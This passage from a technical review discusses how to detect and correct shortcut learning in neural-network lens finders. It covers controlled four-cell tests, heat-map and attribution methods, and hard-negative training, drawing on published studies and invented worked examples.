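To test for the shortcut, a researcher could take ellipticals that the network has never seen and an equal number of disc galaxies of similar brightness. Each galaxy would appear twice, once unaltered and once with simulated arcs. The arcs should have the same range of sizes and brightnesses around both kinds of galaxy. The correct label is "lens" wherever there is an arc, even around a disc galaxy.

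Let $m_{ga}$ be the mean score in a cell, where $g$ is 1 for an elliptical and 0 for another galaxy, and $a$ is 1 with an arc and 0 without. The two effects are

$$\text{effect of the galaxy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{11}-m_{01}) + (m_{10}-m_{00})\right]$$

$$\text{effect of the arc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{11}-m_{10}) + (m_{01}-m_{00})\right]$$

Each effect is the average change in score when one cue appears and the other stays the same. The table applies these formulas to invented scores for two networks.

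| Invented mean scores | Network that relies on arcs | Network that relies on the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptical with an arc | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Elliptical without an arc | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Other galaxy with an arc | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Other galaxy without an arc | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Effect of the galaxy** | **0.05** | **0.85** |
| **Effect of the arc** | **0.85** | **0.09** |

These networks would have the same accuracy on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose that half of its images are ellipticals with arcs, and that the non-lenses are 5 percent unlensed ellipticals and 95 percent other galaxies. If every score is close to 0 or 1, the mean score in a cell is also the share of images that the network flags. Both networks find 95 percent of the lenses. The first flags 5 percent of each kind of non-lens. The second flags 81 percent of the unlensed ellipticals and 1 percent of the other galaxies, which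 is also 5 percent of all the non-lenses (0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.05), so both networks are 95 percent accurate.

Five hundred separate images in each cell are enough for the four-cell test to detect a difference this large, because the standard error of either effect is then at most about 0.02.

### When one cue depends on another

The two averages can mislead when a cue matters only in combination with another. Of two more invented networks, one flags an image only if it has both cues, and the other flags an image if it has either.

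| Invented mean scores | Needs both cues | Accepts either cue |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptical with an arc | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Elliptical without an arc | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Other galaxy with an arc | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Other galaxy without an arc | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Effect of the galaxy** | **0.47** | **0.47** |
| **Effect of the arc** | **0.47** | **0.47** |

The effects are identical for the two networks, although the first rejects 95 percent of unlensed ellipticals and the second flags 90 percent of them. The networks differ in the interaction, which is the effect of the arc on ellipticals minus its effect on other galaxies. It is 0.86 for the first and −0.84 for the second. A report of the test should therefore give all four means as well as the effects.

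An interaction in the scores does not prove that the network has learned to combine the cues. Suppose a network's total $z$ starts at −9 and gains 6 for an elliptical and 6 for an arc, whether or not the other is present. The scores are then about 0.0001 with neither cue, 0.05 with one and 0.95 with both, almost the same as for the network that needs both. Calculating the effects from $z$ instead of the score shows that they add.

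Colour, a companion galaxy or the position of a counter-image might also affect the classifier only in certain combinations. If each cue has two settings, three cues give eight combinations and ten give 1,024, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

### How many unlensed ellipticals a test needs

A few hundred images can reveal a large effect, but a survey needs a very low false positive rate, and demonstrating one takes many more. If a network flags a share $f$ of unlensed ellipticals, the chance that it flags none of $n$ independent ones is $(1-f)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $f$ is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

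$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Finding no false positives among 300 ellipticals shows only that the false-positive rate is probably below 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 ellipticals. In their 2018 search, Jacobs and colleagues hoped that future surveys would achieve one in 100,000 or better, which would take about 300,000 ellipticals to confirm.

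A single false positive raises the bound to about 4.7/$n$, so the same demonstration would need 47,000 ellipticals. A good network could easily produce a false positive. If its true rate were one in 30,000, it would have only a 37 percent chance of classifying 30,000 ellipticals without one.

Existing test sets are usually too small for this. Vincken and colleagues tested AstroVink on about 30,000 non-lenses of mixed types. If 5 percent were ellipticals, even finding no false positives among them would only put the false-positive rate for ellipticals below one in 500. If the share were 27 percent, as for luminous red galaxies in the main training mixture of *HOLISMOKES -- XI*, the bound would be one in 2,700.

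Altered copies of images do not make up for a shortage of independent galaxies. AstroVink's developers made 14 cropped, flipped or rotated versions of each image, but the resulting 37,800 images of luminous red galaxies still showed only about 2,700 different galaxies.

Some of the galaxies will be lenses. At the rate of one in 150 found among massive galaxies in Euclid images, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 200 lenses. Experts would have to inspect every image the network flagged and remove the real lenses before counting the false positives.

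Some searches can tolerate a false positive rate higher than one in 10,000 among ellipticals. If one massive galaxy in 150 is a lens and the network finds 80 percent of the lenses, half of the massive galaxies it flags will be lenses when the false positive rate is about 0.54 percent. A test on about 560 unlensed ellipticals that produced no false positives would be enough to show that the rate was below this.

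### Whether edited images are a fair test

Some edited images are unlike anything in the training set. Jacobs and colleagues call a network's behaviour on such images "undefined and unpredictable", and one of their networks gave unlensed ellipticals higher lens scores when the images were blurred. Erasing the galaxy from a lens leaves an arc on empty sky, which may not appear in the training set. A low score could mean that the network relies on the galaxy, or only that the image is unlike those it was trained on.

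Using disc galaxies instead of empty sky makes the images more natural, but the training set may also lack discs with arcs. The two cells with ellipticals matter most for testing the shortcut, and they are also safer, because most training sets contain many ellipticals with arcs and at least some without. An unaltered elliptical needs no editing, so a high score for it cannot result from editing.

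Simulated arcs raise a different problem, because the network may detect flaws in the simulation rather than the shape of the arc. The test would then exaggerate the arc's effect and make the network look better than it is.

As a control, the researcher can add an unlensed source by the same procedure, leaving out only the bending of its light. Lensing also makes a source appear brighter, so the researcher should make the unlensed source as bright as the arc and place it at a typical Einstein radius from the centre of the foreground galaxy.

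Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a network gives a mean score of 0.05 to plain ellipticals, 0.60 after the addition of an unlensed source and 0.95 after the addition of a lensed one. Adding any source, lensed or not, accounts for 0.55 of the total increase of 0.90, so comparing only the first and last scores would overstate the effect of the arc. The network might be detecting traces of the simulation or responding to any blue companion. Pasting in real neighbouring galaxies from the same survey would help separate these explanations.

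Published tests of lens finders do not seem to include this control. The random patches in the X-ray study are a close equivalent, because they also separate the effect of particular content from the effect of editing the image.

Researchers can also remove the arcs from images of real lenses, so that the traces of editing are in the image without arcs. If removing real arcs lowers the score about as much as adding simulated ones raises it, then a learned association between editing traces and lenses could not explain both results.

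## Searching for shortcuts nobody suspects

Subgroup tests and edited images only help once someone suspects a particular cue, such as the foreground galaxy. But one lens finder learned to use the orientation of Euclid's PSF, a cue that people could not see and would hardly have thought to test. Several methods search for such cues without needing a guess first. They examine which parts of an image affect the score, which images the network gets wrong, which training images influenced an answer, or what individual units in the network respond to. These methods can only propose candidates, so a controlled test, such as adding the cue to some images and removing it from others, is then needed to confirm that the network relies on it.

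### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

One widely used method for making heat maps comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It starts from the last convolutional layer, where each filter has produced a feature map, a small grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of cells, and $y$ the network's total for the class before it becomes a score. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight:

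$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

The weight is the average rate at which the total rises as the map's values rise. The heat in each cell is then

$$\text{heat}_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big) .$$

The program sets negative sums to zero because they count against the class. It then stretches the grid to the size of the image and lays it on top.

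Selvaraju and colleagues used the method to find a shortcut in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training images were the top 250 results for each job from an image search engine. The network did well on other search results but reached only 82 percent accuracy on a separate test. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers then found that 78 percent of the doctors in the search results were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy rose to 90 percent. Gender is a cue that anyone can see and name, and counting the images was enough to show that it correlated with the job.

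Even in ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM agrees only loosely with more direct measurements. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the classifier's score changed, and found a rank correlation of 0.25 between those changes and Grad-CAM's heat maps. Earlier heat-map methods did worse, at 0.17 to 0.22.

### Arcs smaller than a cell

For two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the final grid has 14 by 14 cells. Such networks usually take images 224 pixels wide, so each cell is about 16 pixels wide, which is fine enough to separate a face from a stethoscope.

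Each pixel in Dark Energy Survey images covers 0.263 arcseconds, and Jacobs and colleagues say lensing becomes detectable at a radius of about 1.3 arcseconds, or five pixels. A ring of that radius is ten pixels across, so one 16-pixel cell can hold both the ring and the whole bright part of the galaxy. If the 100-pixel image were enlarged to 224 pixels, each cell would be about seven original pixels across, still more than the five between the galaxy's centre and the arc. The grid lines may split the system among neighbouring cells, but most of those cells would still contain light from both the galaxy and the arc.

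Suppose one feature map responds to smooth light and has the value 4 in the central cell, while another responds to thin curves and has the value 2 there. Both are zero elsewhere.

| | Weight for smooth light | Weight for thin curves | Heat in the central cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the galaxy | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Network that uses the arc | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The heat maps are identical, although one network ignores the arc and the other ignores the galaxy.

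Jacobs and colleagues published Grad-CAM maps for four simulated lenses and four non-lenses. The maps for the lenses highlight the centre, where the galaxy and the ring both lie, and those for the non-lenses are spread over the image. A network that recognises the galaxy could have produced these maps, and so could one that recognises the lensing. The researchers criticise the maps' low resolution but doubt that sharper ones would help much, because a map shows only where a cue is. Colour, sharpness and brightness at the same place can all affect the network's output.

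Covering part of the image with a small square avoids the coarse grid and can reveal patterns nobody was looking for. Wilde and colleagues made occlusion maps for non-lenses and found a faint, broken ring, about 10 arcseconds across, where covering the image lowered the lens score. They suggest that many training lenses had rings of roughly this size, so the network may have been responding to noise at the usual radius. Adding the same faint light at several different radii would test whether the network uses radius as a cue.

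### Whether people notice an unknown cue

A sharp heat map may not reveal a shortcut to a reader who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they planted a cue in the images of one class, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85 percent of them into the class that had carried the cue in training. For the normal networks, the figure was below 10 percent.

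The researchers compared heat maps using a visual similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They tested four kinds of pixel-level map, but not Grad-CAM. On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the faulty network's maps resembled an ideal map of the tag fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.81. But a person who has never heard of the tag may look only at images without it, where the researchers found no reliable sign of the fault. The blurred background was hard to detect even in images that had it.

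The maps also gave false positives, so a bright spot on a heat map does not prove that the network relies on that part of the image. On dog photographs with a tag, the maps from normal networks had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal map of the tag, although those networks did not use the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw heat maps, others saw concept scores, which measure how much an answer depends on a user-defined feature, and others saw the training images that most influenced the answer. The table gives median ratings.

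| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores made people less keen on the faulty network, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. The training images lowered the normal network's rating as much as the faulty network's.

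The explanations may still have contained some information. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four kinds of heat map had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between faulty and normal networks, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. However, heat maps from two normal networks might also differ.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, responded to the study by replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each of three planted cues (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell from one explanation whether a faulty or a normal network had produced it, and tested it on networks it had not seen. With heat maps, it was right at least 98 percent of the time on one collection of shapes and 72 to 83 percent on the other. On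 the first collection, it did almost as well with images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing wrong in the map.

Heat maps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people miss. But the classifier had learned from 70 faulty networks that all used the same planted cue, so somebody had to know the cue before training the classifier. The experiment doesn't provide a way to find an unknown shortcut.

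### Sorting thousands of heat maps

A reader who sees a few heat maps may miss a cue that affects only some of the images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore had a program sort the maps into groups. Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's output backwards one layer at a time. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, it receives the same share of that unit's relevance:

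$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

The relevance of all the pixels adds up to the classifier's output. The program shrinks the relevance maps to a common size and groups those with similar patterns. A statistic called the eigengap indicates how many clearly separate groups there are, and a person looks at a few examples from each.

The researchers applied this to an older type of image classifier, which is not a neural network, using its maps for pictures of horses. The maps fell into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it lay on a line of text naming the photograph's source, which sat in different places in upright and wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried this text, and nobody had noticed. Cutting out the text greatly weakened the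 classifier's answer. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

A neural network trained on similar pictures did not use the text, but sorting its heat maps revealed that it had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue. Manual inspection of heat maps for all 20 classes had not revealed this shortcut. When the researchers padded the pictures in another way, the network's output changed considerably.

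Sorting worked here because the shortcut appeared in only some pictures of a class and in an unusual place. A lens finder might use a telescope artefact or the edge of an image in the same way, and sorting could well reveal it. The galaxy shortcut is harder to find this way. If a network relied on the foreground galaxy in every lens, all its maps would highlight the centre and form a single group, which a reader might take for normal behaviour. The maps would be more informative if they split into two groups, one with the relevance on the arcs and the other with it on the galaxy's core.

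### Putting explanations into words

Researchers can have other models describe what the maps highlight, instead of asking people to interpret groups of maps. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this for sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. In one version of each training set, every clip of the target sound also contained a second sound, such as laughter with the applause; in the other, the second sound never occurred.

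Their method divides a clip into pieces a tenth of a second long, silences different combinations of them, and estimates how much each piece affects the classifier's answer. It keeps the most important tenth of the clip. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips of one class but not in the other classes. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models support it.

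Before looking at the concepts, the researchers checked which shortcuts the classifiers had learned. They tested each classifier with and without the second sound and averaged its recall on the target and on all other sounds.

| Target and planted sound | Recall with planted sound | Recall without it | What the method named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
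| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | No clock |

The first four classifiers had learned their shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of them but described the fourth, the wind, only vaguely. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the method did not report a clock. It also did not report a planted sound for any classifier trained without one.

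So the method raised no false alarms about the planted sounds, but it produced other false leads. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, it listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers think "explosion" was a mislabelled burst of clapping, while crowd noise was present in most of the clips. Someone who did not know which cue was planted would have had to investigate all three. Four audio models supported "beep", as many as supported "speaking", which was a real shortcut.

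A similar method could work on images by hiding patches and using a vision-language model to describe those that most affect the classifier's output. It should do best with separate objects that have common names, such as a watermark or a hospital bed. In audio, laughter and applause often occur at different moments, so silencing one can leave the other intact, but an arc lies so close to its galaxy that a patch may contain both. A description such as "bright round galaxy" would also be true of nearly every lens, and would not reveal whether the galaxy alone was enough to trigger a detection. A vision-language model is also unlikely to describe a rotated PSF that its training captions never mention.

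### Groups of images with high error

Another approach looks for patterns in the classifier's mistakes, without using explanations. A program converts each labelled test image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It then divides the images into groups and reports those with unusually high error. According to Bolaños and colleagues, a method called DOMINO can also describe each group in words because it uses embeddings shared between images and text.

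Grouping images by their embeddings should make the galaxy rule from the two-cue example easy to find, even if nobody has thought of ellipticals beforehand. Among 10,000 non-lenses, the rule flags 500, all of them ellipticals. If the embedding keeps the ellipticals together and the program forms 100 groups of 100 images, about five groups will have error rates near 100 percent and the rest will have rates near zero.

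Whether the search finds a shortcut depends on the embedding. If it arranged galaxies by brightness, for example, and ellipticals were equally common at every brightness, each group would contain about five errors and no group would stand out. An embedding trained on everyday photographs may not separate galaxy types well.

Chance can also produce a suspicious group. With an average error rate of 5 percent and 100 groups of 100 images, the worst group would typically contain about 11 errors if the mistakes fell at random. A researcher should therefore check a suspicious group on new images of the same kind. More seriously, the test must contain images on which the shortcut fails. If all the non-lenses in the test are spirals, the galaxy rule makes no mistakes, so there are none to group.

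### Tracing an answer to the training images

A network sometimes makes a mistake because the test image lacks a cue, and a heat map of that image cannot highlight a missing cue. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep and left the test pictures unaltered. The trained network often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one of these mislabelled pictures, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which looks like sensible behaviour.

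Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training pictures instead. For every picture, they calculated the gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, which has one number for each weight in the network. They then compared the gradients of a training picture and the test picture:

$$S = \frac{\nabla L_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{test}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{test}}\rVert} .$$

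A small training step on the first picture reduces the loss on the second if $S$ is positive and increases it if $S$ is negative. The researchers then calculated how $S$ depends on each pixel of the training picture, which produces a heat map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square, and the heat map of the top one highlighted the square.

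The two-weight model of galaxies and arcs shows how this could work for lenses. The gradient for an image there is the error multiplied by the two cues, $(g, a)$. Compare a typical training lens, an elliptical with an arc $(1, 0.2)$, with a test lens whose deflector is a disc galaxy $(-1, 0.2)$. Then

$$S = \frac{(1)(-1) + (0.2)(0.2)}{1.04} = -0.96 + 0.04 = -0.92 .$$

Training on the elliptical lens makes the disc lens harder for the network to recognise. The galaxy cue causes this harm (−0.96), while the arc helps slightly (+0.04). A heat map of the disc lens could not show that the problem was the absence of an elliptical galaxy.

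Evidence from real networks, which have millions of weights, is still limited. In a larger test with small pictures, Bacha and George added a coloured patch to between 0 and 100 percent of the training pictures of dogs, and then added the same patch to test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network misclassified more of these ships, and more of the highlighted pixels in the training pictures fell on the patch. But they examined only five ships at each percentage, and the patch was easy to recognise.

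The results depend on the formula. Bacha and George also tried influence functions, which Adebayo and colleagues used to retrieve training images in their study, and found that they often returned unusual or mislabelled pictures. With either formula, the search starts from a particular test image. The sheep search started from an image that the classifier had visibly got wrong, but no such image is available when a shortcut has not yet caused a visible mistake.

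### Units inside the network

Researchers can also search the network itself for units that respond to a cue. For example, *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a score for how much each unit depends on a spurious feature. It reports that networks only partly separate such features from the intended ones, and that the degree of separation depends on the network's design.

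A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them further. It is a small second network that converts the first network's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Its loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the size of the numbers:

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{mean}\sum_j |h_j| ,$$

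where $x$ is the original set of activations, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, $h_j$ the numbers in the longer list and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Ideally, each number then stands for one recognisable feature.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to a collection of skin photographs in which half of the benign growths, but only 0.5 percent of the malignant ones, appeared with a coloured bandage. They found the units whose activity best matched the presence of a bandage and set the top 1 percent to zero. With 25 labelled images from each subgroup, accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 33.5 to 74.9 percent for a ResNet-50 network and from 38.6 to 52.8 percent for an AlexNet network, so the silenced units had clearly affected the answers.

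However, the researchers chose those units using images that people had labelled for bandages, so the method as tested requires knowing the cue in advance. To search for an unknown cue, someone would have to look at the images that activate each unit most strongly and guess what they have in common. That is practical for bandages but less so for subtle patterns of noise. Ahsan and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed roughly level until they had silenced more than 70 percent of the units. Many units therefore have little effect on the answer, so finding one that responds to a suspicious cue is weak evidence that the cue matters.

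### Where networks disagree

If two cues coincide in the training images, separately trained networks may learn different ones. They would then agree on ordinary test images and disagree on images that contain only one of the cues. In the invented four-cell test, the network that relied on arcs and the one that relied on the galaxy gave very different scores to ellipticals without arcs. Someone who knew nothing about either network could sort unlabelled survey images by the difference between the two scores, and unlensed ellipticals would appear at the top.

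Inspecting images that networks rank differently requires no labels. The Euclid networks ranked the same lenses quite differently, so there would be plenty of images to inspect. But their disagreements have many possible causes, including image processing, network design and chance, so most of the images would probably not reveal a shortcut.

Agreement between networks' scores doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same one. Scimeca and colleagues found this with networks trained from different starting points.

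### Traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible to people, even with a good heat map. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn images into embeddings for other programs to use. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to predict how a picture had been taken or processed. The classifier identified the camera's make, the exposure settings and the strength of JPEG compression far more often than by chance. Earlier work had shown that encoders pick up these traces, and Stojnić and colleagues wanted to know why.

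They suspected that the traces help to predict what a picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test the idea, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings and recompressed the photographs, varying the share that received their class's settings instead of random ones.

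The simple classifier read the JPEG settings from the embeddings more accurately as this link grew stronger. The networks became better at recognising objects in test pictures with the same link and worse on the original test pictures, as they would with any shortcut. When the link was strongest, the embeddings separated two example classes mainly by compression and hardly at all by what the pictures showed. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, neither of which the researchers had linked to the classes. Learning one invisible trace seems to have made the networks more sensitive to others.

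A heat map would help little here because compression affects the whole picture. Stojnić and colleagues found the traces by testing for specific properties, without needing to see the traces or suspect any one of them. The same approach could work wherever images come with records, though it would miss any cue that nobody recorded. Astronomers could train simple classifiers to predict, from a lens finder's activations, the sharpness of the exposure, the position on the detector or the version of the simulation software.

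A successful prediction would show only that the information is present. In a network trained on the original ImageNet pictures, the traces were easy to read in the early layers but harder in the deeper ones, so the network had partly discarded them before giving its answer. To test whether a lens finder uses an exposure's sharpness, astronomers could compare its scores for the same galaxies in sharper and blurrier exposures from the same survey.

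## Changing the training data or the training method

If tests show that a lens finder relies on the foreground galaxy, its developers can change the non-lenses in the training set, remove the galaxy from the images, or change the training objective.

### Matched negatives

The most direct remedy is to use the same galaxies in both classes, as in Jacobs and colleagues' set A, so that the galaxy no longer predicts the label. The extra images take almost no work to obtain, because the simulators already have them.

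Later steps can easily undo the match between positives and negatives. In *HOLISMOKES -- XI*, the simulated lenses and the unlensed ellipticals came from the same parent sample of luminous red galaxies. But the researchers kept a simulation only if the arcs were brighter than the galaxy's light at the same position. This rule excluded many large galaxies from the positives, while similar galaxies could still appear among the negatives. When the researchers examined seven of their better networks, all seven missed most of the real lenses with large foreground galaxies. They attribute this to the missing positive examples. The networks may also have learned that a large galaxy counts against lensing, which would be the galaxy shortcut in reverse. Removing the unlensed version of a galaxy whenever its simulated version is rejected would prevent this.

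### Hard-negative mining

Matched negatives help only with galaxies that resemble deflectors. Hard-negative mining finds other objects that the network mistakes for lenses. Developers train a network, run it on survey images and ask people to inspect the highest-scoring objects. They label the rejected objects as non-lenses, add them to the training set and train again.

The two-cue example shows how this could remove the galaxy shortcut. In set B, 5 percent of the non-lenses had an elliptical, and the galaxy rule was the most accurate as long as that share stayed below 10.5 percent. A network that follows the galaxy rule makes all its false detections on ellipticals. If mined ellipticals replace 6 percent of the non-lenses, the share rises to 10.7 percent. The posterior probability that an elliptical without an arc is a lens then falls from 0.68 to just under 0.5, so the galaxy rule is no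 longer the most accurate.

The result is different if the first network has learned the full posterior, because its highest-scoring mistakes are then ellipticals with something that looks like an arc. Replacing 6 percent of the non-lenses with these lowers the posterior for an elliptical with an arc from 0.997 to 0.94, but the posterior for an elliptical without one stays at about 0.69. The second network would still flag plain ellipticals at a threshold of 0.5. A strict threshold would exclude them, but the error would remain, because mining selects the mistakes that the first network ranks highest and can miss the others.

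### The Euclid ablation

Fogliardi and colleagues published the most detailed evidence on hard negatives in November 2026. They ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time, using 13,000 non-lenses that earlier networks had flagged in Euclid's first search. Volunteers had rejected 8,800 of them. Experts had rejected the other 4,200 after volunteers let them through, so these should resemble lenses more closely.

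The researchers trained two versions of a convolutional network with about 87.5 million weights. One received only the visible band, and the other received colour images that combined the visible and near-infrared bands. Both versions started from a network already trained to describe galaxy shapes. Their training then had two stages:

- **Simulation stage:** 10,096 simulated lenses, the 8,800 volunteer-rejected objects, and 2,496 other non-lenses, mostly image artefacts such as diffraction spikes.
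- **Real-data stage:** 1,478 real lenses, the 4,200 expert-rejected objects, 192 artefacts, and 280 doubtful candidates that had received low grades and that the researchers decided to label as non-lenses.

To compare training sets, they tested each network on 15,070 grade A and B lenses and 19,999 randomly selected non-lenses. They counted each non-lens 3,300 times, to imitate a search of 66 million objects. Their main measure was the average precision $P$ over the range of recall $R$ from 75 to 100 percent:

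$$\frac{1}{0.25}\int_{0.75}^{1} P(R)\,dR .$$

| Training data | Visible band | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Final version, as described above | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| **Changes to the real-data stage** | | |
| Volunteer-rejected objects replace expert-rejected ones, no artefacts | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| The same, without the 280 doubtful candidates | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| The same, with the original lens grades instead of rechecked ones | 5.7% | 4.5% |
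| **Changes to the simulation stage** | | |
| Expert-rejected objects replace about half of the volunteer-rejected ones | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| No artefacts | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| No artefacts and no simulated lenses in galaxy clusters | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| No simulation stage | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The first two rows give the closest comparison of the two grades of hard negative, because they differ only in the grade and the 192 artefacts. Using the harder objects almost doubled precision for the visible-band network and more than doubled it for the colour network.

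Part of this difference comes from the 280 doubtful candidates, which did considerable harm when the other non-lenses were easier to tell from lenses. One possible reason is that the doubtful candidates then made up a large share of the non-lenses that closely resembled lenses, and some may have been real lenses. They would have had less influence among 4,200 expert-rejected objects. Fogliardi and colleagues say their experiments cannot identify the mechanism.

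Using expert-rejected objects as harder negatives in the simulation stage, as well as in the second stage, made both final networks worse. The researchers suggest that the networks then had less new material to learn from in the second stage. This is plausible, since a network learns little from images on which its error is already small.

Omitting the simulation stage reduced precision at high recall the most, by 84 percent for the visible band and 75 percent for colour. Yet the colour network's average precision over the whole range of recall rose from 0.30 to 0.41. Developers who selected networks by this average would have chosen the version without the simulation stage, which was much worse at finding the last quarter of the lenses.

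### How far to trust the ablation

Some of these differences depend on very few images. At 75 percent recall, the final visible-band network had a precision of 25 percent, or about 10 false positives among the 19,999 non-lenses. The version in the table's second row had about 34, and the one without a simulation stage had about 128. Those gaps are large enough to be convincing, but smaller ones in the table may not be, particularly as the paper gives one result per configuration and no spread over repeated training runs.

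The test also favours the final networks. Its lenses come from the Euclid catalogue, and the final networks helped choose the catalogue's candidates. Lenses that only a network trained on different data would have found are therefore less likely to be in the test.

When the researchers ran the final networks on the whole survey, average precision at high recall was about 0.1 percent, roughly a fiftieth of the test result. The test results implied that the visible-band network would have slightly more lenses among its 70,000 highest-ranked objects than the colour network. But in the survey, the top 68,021 objects included 9,650 known lenses for the visible-band network and 10,395 for the colour network. If a test on 19,999 random non-lenses can rank two networks in the wrong order, it might do the same for two training sets.

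The ablation does not show whether hard negatives reduced reliance on the foreground galaxy, because none of its results separates ellipticals from other non-lenses. There is some reason to doubt that they did. The lens finder in the ablation appears to be NN5, since only one of the five Euclid finders used near-infrared images, and NN5 is the one whose false positives included many smooth, bright ellipticals despite training on thousands of hard negatives.

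How the researchers collected the two classes might have contributed. According to Vincken and colleagues, Euclid's first search was biased against bright, nearby systems, and a later search of the same area found 72 lenses that it had missed. Fogliardi and colleagues took 68 of their real lenses from that later search and another 50 from a search of massive ellipticals. All their hard negatives came from the first search. If the first search's networks rarely flagged bright galaxies, bright unlensed ones would be scarce among the negatives, and brightness would help predict the label "lens". These lenses were a small part of the training data, so the effect may be slight, and nobody has measured it. Adding unlensed galaxies from the two later searches would be a simple precaution.

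### Retraining AstroVink

Vincken and colleagues used their vision transformer, AstroVink, to compare more directly the value of training on real lenses and hard negatives. They trained the first version only on simulated lenses and ordinary non-lenses, including unlensed versions of the simulated deflectors. In a test with 110 real lens candidates and about 30,000 non-lenses, it ranked 88 of the candidates among its top 500 images.

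The researchers then retrained it on 380 real lenses and 4,726 hard negatives, and at first it became worse. It no longer recognised some lenses like those in the simulations and did not do well on the new examples either. This is called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. To prevent it, they replaced the simulations with real images gradually, 10 percent at a time, and kept the first eight of the network's 12 main blocks fixed. The retrained network ranked all 110 lenses in its top 500, and 109 of them in its top 300. (Fogliardi and colleagues also tried gradual replacement, but found that a direct switch from simulated to real lenses worked better.)

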